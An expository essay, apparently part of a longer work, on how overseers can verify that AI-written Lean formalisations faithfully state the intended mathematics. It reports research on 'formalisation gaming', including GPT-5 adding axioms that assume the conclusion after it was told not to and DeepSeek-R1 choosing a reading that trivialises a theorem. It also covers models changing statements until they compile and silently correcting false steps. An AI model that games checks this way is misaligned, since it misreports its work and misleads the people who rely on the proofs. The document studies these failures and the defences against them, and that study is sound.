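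*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate theorem statements into Lean, using 227 statements from four university textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. The systems had to write only the statement, with a placeholder for the proof. The researchers could not compare each output with a correct answer, because no reference translations existed and a statement can have several good translations.

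They instead required each output to compile and to score at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from each of two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Faithfulness here means agreement between the formal statement and the textbook. The best of the eight systems in their main comparison was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could draft, search the library and read Lean's error messages. Its output compiled for 198 of the 227 statements but met both requirements for only 131.

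Three people then reviewed the 67 outputs that compiled but that the judges rejected, without knowing the judges' grades. By majority, they confirmed 54 as errors and found the other 13 faithful. So at least 54 of the agent's 198 compiled statements, more than a quarter, did not mean what the textbook meant. The outputs the judges accepted were much more reliable. An expert agreed with the judges on 67 of a random sample of 70.

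Human reviewers also disagreed about what faithfulness requires. One textbook statement says that the map sending $x$ to $(x, 1)$ is an injective homomorphism, which means that it respects multiplication and sends different elements to different pairs. An AI system wrote a Lean statement that asserts only injectivity, because the map's type in Mathlib already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Both AI judges gave the statement full marks, but two of the three human reviewers rejected it and the third accepted it.

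Zhang and colleagues also varied the agent's tools. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the improvement in how often the agent's output compiled, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of statements that failed the faithfulness criterion. An agent that revises a statement until the errors stop can get it to compile by changing its meaning. Weaker systems had smaller gaps between compilation and acceptance, only 1.3 percentage points in one case, mainly because little of their output compiled.

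Newer models did far better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted translations of 83 per cent of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent from GPT-5.2 itself. All three translated without tools. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiled translations by the two newer models, but a further review classified only 4 of them as translation errors, so by this measure the judge now makes more mistakes than the translators. In nine cases, Lean confirmed that two outputs with different grades were equivalent.

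AI models also did that further review, and they included Claude Opus 5.5, so it was assessing some of its own translations. The researchers had checked the method against human verdicts, but only on outputs from other systems. Textbook statements also rely heavily on notions that Mathlib already defines, so the low error rate may not carry over to research papers, where a translator often has to write the definitions too.

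### Why each new safeguard let another error through

Porto met several of these errors in turn while building a system to judge whether a mathematical paper contains anything new. The system first has an AI model translate the paper's theorems into Lean. At the start, it accepted any file that compiled, and he then tightened the rules after each failure:

1. In the first run, all five files were empty. An empty file contains no errors, so it compiles. Porto began to require at least one substantial declaration.
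2. The model defined "congruent number" as True, which counted as a declaration. Porto changed the instructions to forbid trivial definitions.
3. For the same paper, the model then wrote a correct definition and left out the theorem.
4. In another file, the central definition had a gap marked "sorry". The system had a rule against unfinished work, but its check did not look inside that definition.
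5. A theorem in the form of an equivalence came out in one direction only. Every definition in the file was faithful and the remaining half was correct.

Porto later read seven translations that had compiled, and judged four of them faithful. One of the other three was about percolation, the study of random connections in a network. It defined the random event as the set of all outcomes, so the event was certain to happen.

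The sample is too small to support an error rate. It is also lopsided, because the four faithful translations all came from papers on which Porto had compared several models and chosen the best, while the three faulty ones came from other papers. He concludes that no automatic test can replace a human reader. His experience shows that rules about the form of a file are not enough, since each of the five files obeyed the rules in force at the time. But an AI model that compares meanings is a different kind of test. In a separate audit by Zhang and colleagues, two AI judges, together with the requirement to compile, agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 outputs.

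AI judges have also failed on a much larger project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 declarations. The team had relied mainly on other AI systems to check faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the result. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed success on 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another reported that the translation in the algebraic geometry folder had succeeded on exactly the results already in Mathlib. These remarks come from an online discussion of particular books, not an audit of the whole library. Still, the second remark suggests that the system failed where it had to supply its own vocabulary.

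### Do AI models cheat when they write the axioms themselves?

Kim and colleagues asked whether AI models produce unfaithful translations because these are easier to prove. They use the term "formalisation gaming" for a translation error that allows a proof which a faithful translation would not have allowed. This definition depends only on the result, so applying it does not require knowing whether the error was deliberate.

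One study used 303 logic puzzles in English, each with a few premises and a conclusion. A model had to decide whether the conclusion followed, was contradicted or remained uncertain. To do this, the model invented predicates for the puzzle, translated the premises into axioms and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation in Lean. The predicates are all new vocabulary, and the base language has none of its own, so nearly any consistent set of axioms is conservative. An unwarranted axiom such as "Max won" implies nothing new in the base language.

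In the first experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each did the whole task in one go. In some runs, the researchers told the model which answer to prove, and ran every puzzle in both directions. In another version, they hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove the requested answer. An AI judge reviewed 124 errors from across these conditions and classified 95 as having a faithful translation. The translation was unfaithful in 35 per cent of errors with the hint and 16 per cent without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming.

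The researchers then had a model write the axioms and theorem in one stage and the proof in another, and told it not to change the axioms or theorem in the second stage. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. After the researchers removed faulty puzzles, 105 of these cases remained. In 59 of them the added axioms assumed the conclusion, and in 12 they introduced a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof. In the larger set of 203 puzzles, GPT-5's wrong answers of "true" or "false" rose from 21 to 111 over three runs.

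DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the first stage, though it almost never added axioms at the second. In one puzzle, a premise concerned a win at a place, and the conclusion concerned a win at an event held there. Connecting them requires an extra rule that whoever wins at the place wins at the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as a claim about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading to prove the theorem. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Its final answer was still "uncertain", because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate.

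A program that compares the two files can detect GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's error, because both files contain the same wrong premise. The AI judge also missed errors of this kind, as when DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in a puzzle as a design that Max adores. The one-stage experiment had no earlier file to compare with, so it offered fewer ways to catch a changed axiom. Its negative result therefore covers only errors that left a trace, such as a wrong answer or a proof in both directions.

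Conservativity rules out contradictory axioms, unlike the other errors in this section. But a theorem can take the same contradiction as a hypothesis, and then the extension is conservative and the theorem is vacuously true, as with the safety certificates.

### A Navier–Stokes paper that does not match its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop infinite values in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a paper containing a claimed proof by its AI models that blow-up occurs, with a Lean proof to support it.

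Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some of the paper's lemmas differ from their closest counterparts in Lean. One lemma concerns functions on a torus, which for this purpose is a square whose opposite edges are joined. Let $N$ be the operation of taking a derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let $N^{-1}F$ be the function with average 0 whose derivative in that direction is $F$. The lemma bounds $N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives in terms of the derivatives of $F$. In the paper, the bound is

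$$\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m} \leq C_m\,\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}},$$

where the subscript $C^m$ means that the norm takes the largest value among the function and its derivatives up to order $m$. In Lean, the corresponding bound has $m+5$ in place of $m+4$.

To see where the numbers come from, write $F$ as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$, each a pair of whole numbers. Control over $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ makes the wave at frequency $k$ smaller than a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the answer multiplies this by at most $|k|^m$, and undoing $N$ multiplies it by at most a constant times $1+|k|$. What remains is

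$$|k|^m\,(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} \;\leq\; (1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = r^{-2}$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets an exponent of −4, for which the sum is also finite.

The paper's bound is stronger, because it gives the same control from less information about $F$. The Lean proof does not establish that bound. It uses its own weaker one, and the kernel has checked every step from there to the end, so the final theorem does not depend on whether the paper's version is true. As with the Riemann Hypothesis, the final theorem's own statement is what has to be right.

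A second, deeper mismatch concerns a bound on an integral involving pressure, which the paper uses to help show that two solutions of the equations coincide. The paper's bound depends only on a measure of the difference in velocity within a region. The Lean bound also depends on a measure of how sharply that difference varies from point to point, and its proof takes a different route. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, so readers cannot simply infer the paper's bound from the Lean one.

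Bastounis and colleagues object to using the Lean proof as evidence for the paper's argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and neither mismatch shows that it is. In a small experiment, they gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who took the Lean file as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted the wrong factorisation.

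Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, and says Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. If the proofs are distinct, the mismatches are not translation errors, because the Lean proof was never a translation of the paper, but it also means that no proof checker has examined the paper's own lemmas. Mathematicians who want to understand why blow-up occurs, or to reuse the bound with four extra derivatives, have to check the written argument by hand.

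### Is faithful translation impossible in principle?

Bastounis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why mistranslation happens. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables $n, x_1, \ldots, x_k$, and picks the one at position $e$ in the list. Call this polynomial $p_e$. For some natural numbers $n$, the equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$$

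may be unsolvable, whichever natural numbers we try for the other variables. The textbook defines $n_e$ as the smallest such $n$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The algebra is trivial, but $n_e$ may not exist. For example, it doesn't exist for the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$, because the equation has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation yields $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, and the identity compiles. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage when $n_e$ does not exist.

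They prove that if $k \geq 9$, no computer program can decide for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists. The proof builds on the negative solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no program can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Deciding whether $n_e$ exists is harder still, because it means deciding whether there is some $n$ for which no solution exists. A program could not do this in every case even if it could consult a device that correctly reported whether any given program halts. They add further layers of "there is" and "for all" to obtain questions at every level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty, which is the basis for their slogan that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

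The theorem is correct, but it concerns the worst case. It shows that no translator can answer for every text without ever making an error, and human translators have no known way around this limit. It does not rule out a translator that is faithful whenever it answers and sometimes reports that it has no answer. It also does not establish how often real texts contain such questions. Similarly, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it is provable, yet people and AI systems prove theorems every day.

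A translator may not need to find out whether $n_e$ exists. It could add the textbook's hidden assumption to the theorem as a hypothesis: *if* there is an $n$ for which the equation has no solution, and $n_e$ is the smallest such $n$, then the identity holds. This version is easy to write in Lean and true whether or not $n_e$ exists. Whether it is faithful to the textbook depends on whether a translation should state assumptions that the author left implicit.

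The theorem also does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. A reader who understands both formulas can notice that one bound has $m+4$ and another has $m+5$ without solving an undecidable problem. Bastounis and colleagues show an exchange in which GPT-6 Astra found this difference in under four minutes, after they had told it which lemma worried them. Their simpler explanation is more convincing. If a system stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof, nothing requires it to preserve the argument it started with.

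### What does it mean for Yang–Mills theory to exist?

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved existence for pure Yang–Mills theory, a version that describes the force fields without matter, but it did not claim a proof of the mass gap.

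In the Yang–Mills problem, the dispute is about the final theorem, because someone has to define "exists", whereas with the Navier–Stokes paper it was about the steps in between. Physicists already calculate with Yang–Mills theory, but to show that it exists, mathematicians want an object that satisfies a list of basic requirements for any quantum field theory, such as the Wightman axioms, and that is recognisably the theory physicists use. The second condition is essential because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies the Wightman axioms, so "there is a quantum field theory in four dimensions" can be proved without any work on Yang–Mills.

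The model produced a written proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross, and the group at first kept it private. In a statement of 3 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports, and published about a million lines of Lean. They said they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page written proof.

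On 25 November the committee disclosed that the first version of the formal theorem, which OpenAI offered as the test of its claim, was inadequate. Douglas and colleagues write that it was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. This is a specification error, since something other than Yang–Mills theory could have met the requirement. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Running a proof checker on the original statement could not have shown that the construction met this higher standard. The committee wrote that, for a problem like this one, a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced.

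The argument continued after the committee's approval. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit points to the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques establish properties of the result. A compactness argument starts from a sequence of approximations and shows that some selection from them converges. For instance, 0, 1, 0, 1, … has selections that converge to 0 and others that converge to 1. A compactness argument therefore proves that a limit exists, but not that it is unique, and we may know little about its properties.

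Woit argues that OpenAI's model proved this kind of existence but did not separately establish the mass gap or anything comparable. He therefore calls it extremely misleading to present the result as part of the prize problem. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper states that it does not prove the limit is unique as the volume of space grows to infinity.

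Jaffe, who co-wrote the exclusion, is on the committee that approved the result, and the article carried by Mint quotes Witten as calling the proof a "very important milestone". Their opinions carry some weight, but they do not answer Woit's objection. The official description allows compactness if a proof also establishes enough about the limit, for example the axioms and the mass gap. Whether OpenAI's theorem meets that condition depends on which properties its formal statement includes and whether they are enough. People can agree that the Lean proof is valid and concerns Yang–Mills theory, but disagree about whether it proves existence in the sense of the prize.

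On 25 November, the committee released all its remaining material, marked as unassessed. Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that this material includes the 1,147-page manuscript, which also covers a theory of quarks and a theory based on a symmetry group called SU(5). OpenAI had described the SU(5) theory as a "unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Woit replies that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model uses to give particles their masses, and therefore has nothing to do with the Standard Model. He describes the committee's assessments of these two parts as highly incomplete.

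## How can an overseer check that a new definition means what was intended?

The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem could not use Lean to check whether its definitions were the right ones. Commelin and Topaz (2023) point out in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that nobody can prove that a piece of formal mathematics matches the idea in a mathematician's head. An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a theorem, therefore always has to use some judgement. The available methods differ in how much judgement they require and how hard it is to make.

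### Restating the result in the base language

The safest method is to avoid relying on the new term. An overseer can replace the term with its definition, which preserves the claim but often makes the sentence too long to read. They can also ask for a shorter theorem in the base language that they want for its own sake. For example, operators of the original ten-state machine who receive a proof of "every reachable state is safe" can ask for a proof of "the machine never enters state 7". If the author used the loose definition, under which every number below 10 is safe, they will be unable to supply one. If they do supply one, the base theory also proves the theorem, because the extension is conservative, so the definition of "safe" no longer matters. Robin's inequality served this purpose for the Riemann Hypothesis.

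This method assumes that the overseer understands the base language, including conventions such as 1/0 = 0, and knows which consequence to ask for. The second assumption fails when the new concept is the point of the result. Évariste Galois proved that we can solve a polynomial equation by radicals (using only arithmetic and roots) exactly when a certain group of symmetries of its solutions is "solvable", a technical condition on groups. One consequence is that we cannot solve $x^5 - x - 1 = 0$ by radicals. That statement does not mention groups, so someone who cares only about this equation does not need to check the definition of "solvable group". But Galois's theorem covers every polynomial equation, and mathematicians also use solvable groups outside the study of equations. A slightly wrong definition could give the right answer for this equation and still mislead the next person who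 used it.

One might hope to collect all the base-language consequences of a theory and keep only those. In 1953 William Craig, who also proved the interpolation theorem, showed that this is always possible. Suppose a program can list the axioms of a theory $T'$. By going through all possible proofs, it can also list the theorems of $T'$ that use only base vocabulary: $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3$ and so on. We could take these as the axioms of a new theory, but logicians want to be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom. If a sentence has not appeared on the list after a million steps, it might still appear later. Craig's trick is to replace each $\varphi_n$ with

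$$\underbrace{\varphi_n \wedge \varphi_n \wedge \cdots \wedge \varphi_n}_{n\ \text{copies}},$$

which is equivalent to $\varphi_n$. To find out whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the copies, run the program until it has listed that many theorems, and compare. (If there are several ways to divide the sentence into identical parts, we try each of them.) The new theory has no new vocabulary, and it proves exactly the base-language theorems of $T'$.

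Craig's method gives an overseer little practical help. Its axioms are the base-language theorems of $T'$ with padding, so nobody can understand the theory by reading them. The program that lists them also has to search through proofs in $T'$, which use the new term. And if $T'$ is a conservative extension of $T$, those theorems are the theorems of $T$, so the method only returns a clumsy version of the theory we started with, whether "safe" means $s \neq 7$ or $s < 10$.

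### Proving that the definition agrees with a trusted notion

An overseer who wants to keep the new term $P$ can ask for a proof that it is equivalent to a notion $Q$ they already trust:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \leftrightarrow Q(x)\bigr).$$

Once $P$ is proved equivalent to $Q$, every theorem about $P$ becomes a theorem about $Q$. The author may still prefer to work with $P$ because it is easier to calculate with or leads to shorter proofs. But the equivalence doesn't show that $Q$ is correct, and any mistake in $Q$ carries over to $P$.

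The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. A team led by Commelin and Topaz finished the Lean proof in July 2022. The theorem states that, for a certain space $M$ of measures and another space $V$, the groups $\mathrm{Ext}^i(M, V)$ are zero for every $i \geq 1$. According to the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, the team then joked that they could have "accidentally" defined Ext to be always zero, which would have made the theorem worthless. They added a folder of examples to the project to convince themselves and others that the definitions were right.

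For example, the team constructed the space $M$ from finite approximations to the set on which the measures are defined. An analyst would more naturally describe a measure as a rule that assigns a number to each continuous function, subject to certain conditions. The folder contains a proof that the two descriptions give isomorphic objects, meaning objects with the same structure, so an analyst needs to check only the familiar description.

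If there is no trusted notion to compare with, the author may be able to prove that the new notion is the only one with certain agreed properties. Mathematicians call this a characterisation. Baanen (2025), in *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library*, observes that mathematicians switch freely between several ways of constructing the real numbers, whereas a formal library has to pick one. The Liquid Tensor folder makes the choice unimportant by proving three facts:

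1. Lean's real numbers form an ordered field, a system with the usual arithmetic and order, in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound.
2. Any other ordered field with this property is isomorphic to them.
3. There is only one such isomorphism.

A reader who accepts these properties doesn't need to know how Mathlib builds a real number. This resembles Belnap's uniqueness test, except that it allows the two copies to be isomorphic rather than identical.

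The team did the same for Ext. The groups form a sequence that begins with $\mathrm{Ext}^0(A, B)$, which should be $\mathrm{Hom}(A, B)$, the group of structure-preserving maps from $A$ to $B$. Mathematicians also want the groups for an object to be related in a particular way to the groups for its parts, and they call a sequence with this feature a δ-functor. The team proved that their Ext is universal. This means that if we have another δ-functor $G$ and a suitable map from Hom to its first member, there is exactly one way to extend it to a map from the whole of Ext to $G$. Only one δ-functor, up to isomorphism, can begin with Hom and have this property:

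1. Suppose $E$ and $E'$ both do. Since $E$ is universal, there is a map from $E$ to $E'$ that leaves Hom unchanged. Since $E'$ is universal, there is also a map back.
2. Going from $E$ to $E'$ and back gives a map from $E$ to itself that leaves Hom unchanged. Doing nothing is another such map.
3. There is only one such map, so going there and back is the same as doing nothing. The same argument works starting from $E'$, so $E$ and $E'$ are isomorphic.

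If the team had defined Ext as always zero, the first member of the sequence would have been zero instead of Hom, and this proof would have failed.

A characterisation can still fix the wrong notion. Consider two ways to characterise "safe" for the original ten-state machine, which adds 2 at each move:

- The safe states are the largest set of states that doesn't contain 7.
- The safe states are the largest set of states that doesn't contain 7 and that the machine can never leave.

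Each condition determines exactly one set. The first gives every state except 7, and the second gives only 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, because the machine eventually reaches 7 from any odd state. State 5 is safe by the first condition, although the machine moves from there straight to 7. The choice between the conditions depends on whether the operators are asking about the present or the future, and a proof of uniqueness doesn't settle that.

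### Test lemmas

Authors who can't prove a characterisation can still prove test lemmas, which are theorems that should hold if the definition is right. Commelin and Topaz compare them to programmers' test suites. They call this reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation: if a definition behaves like the intended notion in well-chosen cases, the simplest explanation is that it captures that notion. The main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib, so a short list of tests is much easier to read than all the definitions.

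A good test is one that a plausible wrong definition would fail. For whole numbers $n \geq 1$, the team proved that

$$\mathrm{Ext}^1(\mathbb{Z}/n, \mathbb{Z}/n) \cong \mathbb{Z}/n,$$

where $\mathbb{Z}/n$ is the group of remainders after division by $n$. $\mathrm{Ext}^1(A, B)$ classifies the ways to build a larger commutative group out of $B$ and $A$. With $n = 2$, there are two ways to build a group of four elements from two groups of two. One gives the remainders after division by 4, and the other gives pairs of remainders after division by 2. Ext must therefore have two elements here, and the always-zero definition fails the test. By contrast, $\mathrm{Ext}^1(\mathbb{Z}, B) = 0$ is also a true statement, but it would be useless as a test, because the always-zero definition passes it.

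Overseers also need tests for cases where the definition should not apply. Someone who defines "congruent number" as True can prove that 6 is congruent, which is correct, but cannot prove that 1 is not.

An overseer can also check that something satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. The Liquid Tensor theorem covers every $p$-Banach space $V$, a kind of vector space in which multiplying a vector by $\lambda$ multiplies its length by $|\lambda|^p$. The theorem would be vacuous if the definition accidentally excluded all such spaces, and nearly so if it allowed only the space containing just 0. The folder therefore includes a nontrivial example, the space of infinite sequences $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ for which the sum of the $|a_i|^p$ is finite.

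Authors can also write the tests before the definition, which Commelin and Topaz call "spec driven development". They describe how a team can declare Ext with "sorry" in place of its definition, then state the properties it should have. Other contributors can use those properties right away, and whoever later supplies the definition has to prove them. When the team had to extend Ext to a broader class of objects, results that relied only on the stated properties could stay unchanged. The order matters more when an AI writes both the definition and the tests, because it may otherwise choose tests that the definition is sure to pass.

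### A wrong definition that passes 341 tests

Suppose an AI system defines "prime" as follows:

$$\mathrm{Prime}(n) \;\leftrightarrow\; n > 1 \;\wedge\; n \text{ divides } 2^n - 2.$$

It might prefer this definition because a computer can check the condition quickly, even for large numbers. An overseer tests some cases that should hold, such as 2, 3, 5 and 97, and some that should fail, such as 0, 1, 9 and 91. The definition gives the right answer for all of these, and for every other number from 0 to 340. It also passes some general tests. Fermat's little theorem implies that every prime number satisfies the condition, so we can prove that there are infinitely many "primes".

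The next number is $341 = 11 \times 31$. Since $2^{10} = 1024 = 3 \times 341 + 1$, dividing $2^{10}$ by 341 leaves remainder 1. So does dividing $2^{340}$, which is the product of 34 copies of $2^{10}$. Therefore $2^{341}$ leaves remainder 2, and 341 divides $2^{341} - 2$. With this definition, we can prove that some prime is the product of two smaller numbers greater than 1.

Checking a general law would have caught the error. If a prime divides $a \times b$, it should divide $a$ or $b$, but 341 divides $11 \times 31$ and neither factor. Among numbers greater than 1, only the primes obey this law. Someone who proved that the new notion obeys the law and that every ordinary prime satisfies the definition would know that the definition picks out exactly the primes, and wouldn't need to test individual cases.

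In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg make a general argument of this kind, adapted from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. No matter how many sums a language model has got right, it may have learned a concept other than addition that gives a different answer in some case nobody has tried. For example, it might always have answered that 2 + 2 = 4 and still give 5 on line 1,389 of some future proof.

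This is a stronger objection to trusting a model's informal reasoning than to trusting a definition in Lean. The kernel applies the same definition on every line, and we can prove laws that cover all numbers, including the ones we never test. But if the laws don't fully characterise the intended notion, a deviant notion can still satisfy them. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) makes a similar point about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, concluding that even with documentation and test cases, readers have to fall back on abduction to work out what the proof is about.

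Test lemmas also rely on symbols other than the one being tested. The test for Ext uses the symbol for isomorphism, so if the project had defined that symbol wrongly, the test might have passed even if the definition of Ext was wrong. The Lean community suggests that readers who are still sceptical write more examples or trace the definitions down to Lean's axioms.

### Writing the definition twice

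An overseer can also give two authors the same informal description, have them write definitions independently, and then ask for a proof that the definitions are equivalent. The overseer doesn't need an already trusted notion to compare them with. This method catches slips that only one author makes, and a failed proof can show where the definitions differ. Suppose one author requires a sorting program's output to contain the same numbers as its input, and the other also requires the same number of copies of each. The proof fails because a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 can meet the first definition but not the second. The overseer can then ask the company which behaviour it wants.

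Proving two definitions equivalent is more informative than proving two theorems equivalent, because the definitions have to agree on every input, whereas the theorems only need to be true. Once we have proved both "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem, we can easily prove that each implies the other. Programs that compare theorem statements therefore have to limit how much reasoning they use. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) discusses one such program, BEq+, which allows only a few simple proof methods. When it reports that two statements are equivalent, it is right 98.0 per cent of the time, but it finds only 48.3 per cent of equivalent pairs. It can still wrongly report that two easy theorems are equivalent, such as $n \times 1 = n$ and $n + 0 = n$.

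People don't always agree on what counts as the same statement either. Min and colleagues give the example

$$\int_0^1 2x^3 \ln(x^2 + 1)\,dx > 0.$$

The integral equals ¼, but most readers would reject "¼ > 0" as a translation. They would accept swapping $x^2 + 1$ for $1 + x^2$. In cases between these, whether readers accept a translation depends on how much calculation they do without noticing.

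This method misses misunderstandings that both authors share. If the informal description is ambiguous, both may read it the same wrong way. If both define a "well-conditioned" matrix by the usual formula, forgetting that Lean gives singular matrices an inverse of 0, their definitions will be trivial to prove equivalent, but both will count singular matrices as well-conditioned. Suppose each author gets 10 per cent of definitions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. But if half of each author's mistakes are ones that anyone would make, both will be wrong in at least 5 per cent.

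In an experiment reported in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. AI systems may have even more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text.

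Human translations also contain many errors, so having a human write one of the versions doesn't remove the problem. Min and colleagues report that researchers found 118 mistakes among the 371 human-written formalisations in ProofNet, a widely used test set (31.8 per cent). In PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems, users have found at least 58 errors in 672 statements (8.6 per cent).

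### Comparison files, back-translation and attempts at refutation

Programs such as Comparator, which volunteers used on the Riemann proof, check that a submission proves exactly the theorem in a trusted file. This prevents an AI from substituting an easier theorem. But if the theorem uses a new definition, the trusted file must contain that definition, and someone must check it by other means. The method works best when the statement is easy to write by hand. When Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, mathematicians supplied the target statements, according to Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*.

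In back-translation, one AI model translates the Lean code back into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original text. Min and colleagues warn that this gives no guarantee, because both the translation and the comparison can contain mistakes. The translator may also rely on names, rendering a predicate called Safe as "safe" without working through its definition. An overseer can reduce this risk by replacing the name with something meaningless, such as "x17", before the translation, so that the translator has to work from the definition alone.

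An overseer can try to refute a formal statement, which relies on a proof checker instead of a judge's opinion. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) started from 12,784 steps in mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it false. AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a proving program then tried to prove each translation and its negation. If the program proves the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the meaning, which the paper calls silent correction. If the program refutes the translation of a correct step, the translator has introduced an error.

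In one case, a false step contained the equation $3^x = 5$. The translator, a model called Kimina, declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false conclusion followed vacuously, and the proving program proved it. Kimina had declared $x$ to be a real number when it translated the correct version of the step.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained to translate mathematics into Lean and four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the specialised models frequently turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. The general-purpose models did it much less. This is likely because developers train the specialised models to produce provable statements, and a model can do that by repairing false claims.

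The results depend on the changed steps being false. AI judges considered 97.8 per cent of the changes successful, and human annotators agreed with one of the judges on 95.9 per cent of a sample of 219. The method also cannot show that a translator is faithful, because a system would get a perfect score by translating every correct step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1". Cornish and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful.

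An overseer can test a new definition by preparing true and false claims about the concept and having a program try to prove or refute each one. If the definition of "congruent number" were simply True, the program would immediately prove the false claim "1 is a congruent number". Testing thousands of claims this way takes little effort, but as with testing by hand, it reveals an error only if one of the claims exposes it. To catch the faulty definition of "prime", the false claims would have to include one about 341 or another of the rare exceptions.

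Error rates remain high for research mathematics, where translators often have to supply missing definitions. Jana and colleagues cite a test called ShadowBench, in which the best agent's translations compiled for 61.8 per cent of research-level statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2 per cent. In their own experiments, they counted a theorem as a success if at least one of four attempts stated the original theorem under the same definitions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded on 41.9 per cent and OpenAI's Codex on 34.1 per cent. Adding the researchers' own system, AIProver, as a tool raised these figures to 79.8 and 62.4 per cent. These results somewhat overstate the systems' reliability, since an overseer with no correct version to compare with wouldn't know which of the four attempts to trust.

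There is much less evidence about definitions on their own. Min and colleagues know of only one test set dedicated to translating them, with 86 examples. They also report that on geometry problems using a Lean library other than Mathlib, a specialised Goedel model got 0.0 per cent right, while the general model its developers had started from got 20.6 per cent. The specialised training had apparently taught it Mathlib's conventions but reduced its ability to use other definitions.

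### Should machines build the new abstractions?

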